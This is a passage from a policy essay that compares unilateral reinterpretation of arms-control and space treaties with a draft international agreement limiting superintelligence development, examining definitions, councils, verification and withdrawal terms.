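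The draft also lets a party act without the Council's prior approval when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party should normally try measures such as sanctions first, and may use sabotage or military strikes only if these fail. The draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so China would not have to prove what the company intended. But China would still have to show that the project was above the limit, which is the point in dispute, and attacking an American data centre would risk war between nuclear powers. Sanctions, or a refusal to approve any American training run, would be much more credible.

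China's remaining option would be to adopt the American definition. If the two countries' inspectors then approved each other's projects on that basis, the written limit would still be 10²³ FLOP, but a developer that devoted 90 per cent of its computation to attempts could use ten times as much. Smaller parties could complain, but the Council would not have to act and could amend the agreement without their consent. This would fully hollow out the agreement, but under this draft it would require the two main rivals to cooperate, whereas the United States could pass its space law alone.

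### Objections to the comparison

The space laws came before any real mining, so they did no immediate harm to other governments. A government that disliked the American law could wait for negotiations at COPUOS, because the lunar ice would still be there. But a narrow reading of an AI agreement could let a company start training a more powerful model within weeks. Rivals would have much more reason to resist at once, which weakens the premise that they would copy it, but their resistance would have less time to work. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

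A rival might also leave an AI agreement instead of copying a narrow reading. China could reject the Artemis Accords and stay in the Outer Space Treaty with little disadvantage, because the treaty did not hold back its lunar programme. Staying in an AI agreement while a competitor trained larger models would be a far greater disadvantage. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, ended this way. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. This open collapse is by definition different from hollowing out.

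To discourage withdrawal, the draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The state could still face sanctions or force if it pursues superintelligence. These penalties might keep a dissatisfied government in the agreement, but they would also give it a reason to reinterpret the rules instead of leaving.

Measurable limits are a better answer to the argument, because a number leaves less room for dispute than the word "appropriation". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and say that such caps prevent arguments over qualitative language. Their draft also addresses some ways of evading a limit. For example, developers can perform calculations at different levels of numerical precision, so the draft prescribes two ways of counting FLOP and applies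 the higher total. The dispute over reinforcement learning shows that parties can still argue about what to count, but a more precise definition could settle that question.

Numerical limits are not enough, however. Drawing on earlier research, the drafters estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The limit would become much weaker without anyone reinterpreting it. To prevent this, the draft also restricts research on algorithms, but the research rules rely on words like "significantly" and "dramatically". A government could respect every numerical limit and still undermine the agreement by reading these rules narrowly. Other states would also find this harder to detect than a large training run,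 since a few researchers with ordinary computers may be enough to make progress on some alternative approaches to AI. The comparison with space law is therefore more convincing for research than for large training runs.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The US government once tried to loosen an arms control treaty by reinterpreting it, and failed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one. In Article V, they also agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. This ban was an obstacle to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, launched in 1983, which included research on lasers in space.

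In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems if they used new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for this "broad interpretation". The treaty described a missile-defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate statement, the two sides had agreed to discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if anyone created them. Sofaer concluded that Article V covered only the technologies of 1972. On the traditional, narrow interpretation, the listed components were examples, and Article V covered new technologies too.

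The Soviet Union rejected the broad interpretation, and American allies objected to it. Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the government considered the broad interpretation justified but would keep the programme within the narrow one. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, then studied the records and reported in March 1987 that President Nixon's officials had presented the narrow interpretation to the Senate when it approved the treaty in 1972. Congress then denied funding for tests that would have gone beyond that interpretation. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the President and the Senate had understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation of the 1972 treaty in 1993.

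This history shows that other states and a national legislature can defeat a unilateral reinterpretation, but they had advantages that opponents of the space laws lacked. Nunn could point to an official explanation of what the treaty meant, whereas the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty had left the question of mining open. The Soviet Union had an immediate military interest in the outcome. Congress controlled the money for missile defence, but in 2015 it wrote the disputed reading into law itself, for companies that planned to use private capital. Private companies also carry out most advanced AI development, so if Congress opposed a president's narrow reading of an AI agreement, it could not stop them just by withholding public funds. It would have to pass a law to restrain them, probably over the president's veto.

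The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, even though the broad interpretation had been defeated. President George W. Bush wanted a nationwide missile defence, which neither interpretation allowed, and the United States gave the required six months' notice before leaving.

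## Treaty terms that limit unilateral reinterpretation

Congress defeated the broad interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty years after the Senate had approved the text. Treaty drafters can also include terms that make such reinterpretations harder to adopt. But most of these terms would not have prevented the American and Luxembourg space laws, and the stronger ones make governments less willing to sign.

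### Definitions and technical annexes

Defining a term in a treaty settles its meaning before any government has an interest in interpreting it alone. If the Outer Space Treaty had defined "appropriation" to include removing minerals, Congress could hardly have passed its space resource law and called it compliant. Such a definition could have prevented the national space resource laws, but only if the negotiators had been able to agree on one in 1966.

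Detailed definitions go out of date, so drafters often put them in annexes that are easier to change than the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets a lower bar for technical changes than for amendments. The Convention also combines its lists of chemicals with a general ban, so a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. Member states of the OPCW, which implements the treaty, repeated in the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that the Convention's prohibitions are not limited to the listed chemicals.

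The draft superintelligence agreement goes further with a whitelist. In training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques that the agreement's technical body has approved. Because unlisted techniques are forbidden, a government gains nothing by arguing that a new technique falls outside the wording, as it could under an ordinary ban. A space treaty on this model would have prohibited mining until the parties approved it. Harmless innovations also have to wait for approval, so the draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Governments would then have a reason to stretch those exceptions.

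Annexes also stay current only if the parties can agree to update them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five international security arrangements for lessons about AI. One is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology and revise their control lists by consensus. Russia has impeded updates, so other members have adopted controls outside the arrangement. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member.

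### A conference of the parties

Regular meetings let the parties agree on what a term means without amending the treaty, and so without going back to the US Senate or other legislatures for ratification. Sandler, who proposes such a conference for the Outer Space Treaty, calls this "thickening" the text. The legal basis is Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which later agreements between the parties, and their practice, count in interpreting a treaty. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the UN climate conference may qualify under this article. COPUOS decisions currently do not, because the committee can only make recommendations and its membership differs from the treaty's, though Sandler notes that the parties could give it this role.

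Sandler's draft article creates a conference of all parties that would meet regularly and decide by consensus. The conference could adopt technical standards and guidelines, but could not amend the treaty or add to any party's obligations. Sandler intends it to interpret the treaty, but the draft does not list interpretation among its tasks, and a government that disliked a decision could dismiss it as only a guideline. Creating the conference would also require amending the treaty. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, and Sandler acknowledges that every party would eventually have to accept this one for the consensus system to work.

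Such a conference could not have stopped the American law, because the United States could have blocked any decision against it. Other governments could also have refused to endorse the American reading, and they could have debated it there in 2015, two years before the subject reached the agenda of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee. Sandler would have the conference deal with easier subjects, such as debris and liability, before resources. It might then agree that extraction is lawful if companies show due regard for other states' interests, possibly with some sharing of benefits. That would accept the substance of the national laws but attach conditions.

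A consensus rule can also prevent a conference from reaching a decision. At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, a few countries objected to the accord that leaders had negotiated, so the meeting could only "take note" of it. Under such a rule, every party to the Outer Space Treaty would have a veto, including the many that have no active space programme.

Voting avoids the veto but produces a weaker interpretation, as a dispute over the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. The Convention allows governments to use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russia ended a theatre siege in Moscow with an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, and 129 hostages died. The United States suspected that some countries were using the law-enforcement exemption to hide weapons research. In December 2021 the Convention's conference adopted an "understanding" that the exemption does not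 cover aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. It had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021) and passed by 85 votes to 10 (Lokmat Times, *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*).

A Russian diplomat told TASS that the decision would have no "legal or practical meaning" because the conference had not reached consensus. His objection had a legal basis. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), a conference decision counts as an agreed interpretation only if it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties". Ten parties had voted against the decision, and fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members had voted for it. But Russia can no longer argue that other governments accepted its reading by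 staying silent. A vote on space mining in 2016 could have left a similar record without binding the United States.

### A body that can settle disputes

A court or council can settle a treaty's meaning even when the parties disagree, if they have given it that power. The United States and the Soviet Union gave no body that power in START I, their 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals. A joint commission met several times a year, but both sides had to agree on any interpretation. Wasil and colleagues report that this commission and ordinary diplomacy resolved the disputes that arose. The system depended on both governments wanting it to work. Under the later New START treaty, a similar commission held no session after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

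The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger body, an Executive Council of 41 states that generally decides by a two-thirds majority, so no single government can block it. A comparable council or a court could have ruled on space mining soon after the American law passed. It might well have upheld the law, since the text of the Outer Space Treaty supports Congress's reading, but the ruling would have given that reading an authority that Congress could not. The main obstacle is that powerful states may refuse to submit to such a body. Sandler writes that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its space activities.

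The draft superintelligence agreement reflects this reluctance. If two governments cannot resolve a dispute, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, made up of the United States and China. The Council can ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The Council also controls amendments. Its members must circulate proposed amendments with their reasons, but an amendment takes effect once they agree on it. Other parties can suggest changes, but the Council need not adopt them. They can also attend a review conference every three years, which has no stated power to make decisions.

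The two strongest states thus judge their own conduct. If the accused government could not vote, the accuser would decide alone, because the Council has only two members. The draft allows the Council to add members, and a larger Council that excluded the accused from voting would be more impartial. But it could also outvote the United States or China on a matter either considered vital to its security, which might keep them from joining.

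### Reservations, declarations and draft laws

A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision's legal effect on that state. An interpretive declaration sets out how a state understands a provision, and can have nearly the same effect. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention bans reservations except where it expressly permits them. To stop declarations from being used as reservations, it allows them only if they do not purport to change the Convention's legal effect.

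The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI may become. It permits only one reservation, for federal states. But each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change this declaration at any time. A government can therefore reduce its companies' duties without making a reservation.

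Rules on reservations would not have affected the space laws, because the United States and Luxembourg were already parties to the Outer Space Treaty when they passed them. A duty to notify other parties of draft laws would at least have applied. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade imposes such a duty for certain product regulations and requires governments to allow time for comments. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to share information about their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable", but does not mention legislation. Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must report on their measures within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, which may be too late to influence a law.

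Notification would take little effort, but governments would not have learned much from it in 2015, because Congress debated its bill in public. It might even have helped the United States, since a formal notice arguably calls for a reaction, and a small foreign ministry that missed the deadline could appear to have agreed by its silence. Drafters can prevent this by stating in the treaty that silence is not consent. They would also have to cover more than legislation, since the Reagan administration announced its reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on television.

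### Verification

Inspectors can establish what a state is doing, whatever its government calls it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after defections in 1989 and 1992. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need robust verification.

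Under the draft superintelligence agreement, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must first give the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. If an American law excluded the model's practice attempts from the official count, as in the earlier example, the United States could defend that method of counting, but the technical body could still tell from the code how much computation the attempts used.

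The draft requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. This means the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it.

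Verification would not have stopped the national space resource laws, because countries passed them openly. Verification can also expose industrial and military secrets. The United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly out of concern for proprietary information. The US ambassador also argued that a cheating state could still hide work in undeclared facilities.

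### Withdrawal

A government that dislikes a treaty can leave instead of reinterpreting it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps training computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the cap, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

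Finke would also let a party withdraw early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so the parties could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The draft superintelligence agreement, by contrast, has no time limit and requires twelve months' notice.

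Easy exit has not prevented governments from reinterpreting treaties in the past. The United States could have left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice when it announced the broad interpretation in 1985. It could have left the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, without penalty, when it passed its space resource law. In both cases it wanted to escape one restriction and keep the rest of the treaty, which withdrawal would not have allowed. Still, Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty, and a government that cannot easily leave likewise has more reason to look for a convenient reading.

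Therefore, probably only governments that have turned against the whole treaty would use an easy exit instead of reinterpreting its terms. For other governments, an easy exit may make reinterpretation easier, because a powerful state can threaten to leave unless its partners tolerate its reading.

A fixed term has a better chance of reducing the temptation to reinterpret a treaty unilaterally, since a dissatisfied government knows when it can renegotiate. But Finke notes that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. The conditions for relaxing the limits can also be ambiguous. Scher and colleagues suggest one condition could be an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, but a government eager to build superintelligence could announce that this consensus existed. Finke would prevent this by requiring the parties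 to agree on the conditions, though a government that wanted no limits could refuse every proposal and wait for the term to end.

### The case for vague terms

All these terms work only if governments still join the treaty. The Space Review argues that the Outer Space Treaty's open wording let rivals accept shared rules while keeping room to protect their future interests. The treaty banned territorial claims and the placing of nuclear weapons in orbit. If negotiators had insisted on settling who could own lunar minerals, they might have lost or delayed both bans.

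The Moon Agreement offers some support for this view, because it dealt with resources much more explicitly and attracted few parties. But many governments also disliked its plan for sharing benefits, so precision may not have been the only reason they did not join.

Governments have also preferred loose terms in their first binding AI treaty. The Council of Europe's convention exempts activities that protect national security and excludes national defence. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and their conference can only make recommendations on interpretation. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports that the convention had 21 signatures by September 2026, including that of the United States. The European Union became its first party that May. A stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures, but these terms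 would do little to restrain a government that wanted to reinterpret the convention.

A precise text can also become obsolete. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods. They therefore define AI broadly, and concede that the definition may be too broad. They would rather limit what models can do than how much computation developers use, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

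Drafters can start with general terms and add detail later. Like the Outer Space Treaty, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was a Cold War agreement about territory beyond national control, and its parties have since built a detailed legal system around it through further agreements. Sandler suggests that the Outer Space Treaty might have included a conference of the parties if states had negotiated it a decade later, when such conferences had begun to appear. Adding detail later works only if the parties clarify the terms before someone has a strong interest in reading them narrowly. The parties to the Outer Space Treaty have had almost sixty years to do this for lunar mining, but AI developers will probably have such an interest sooner.
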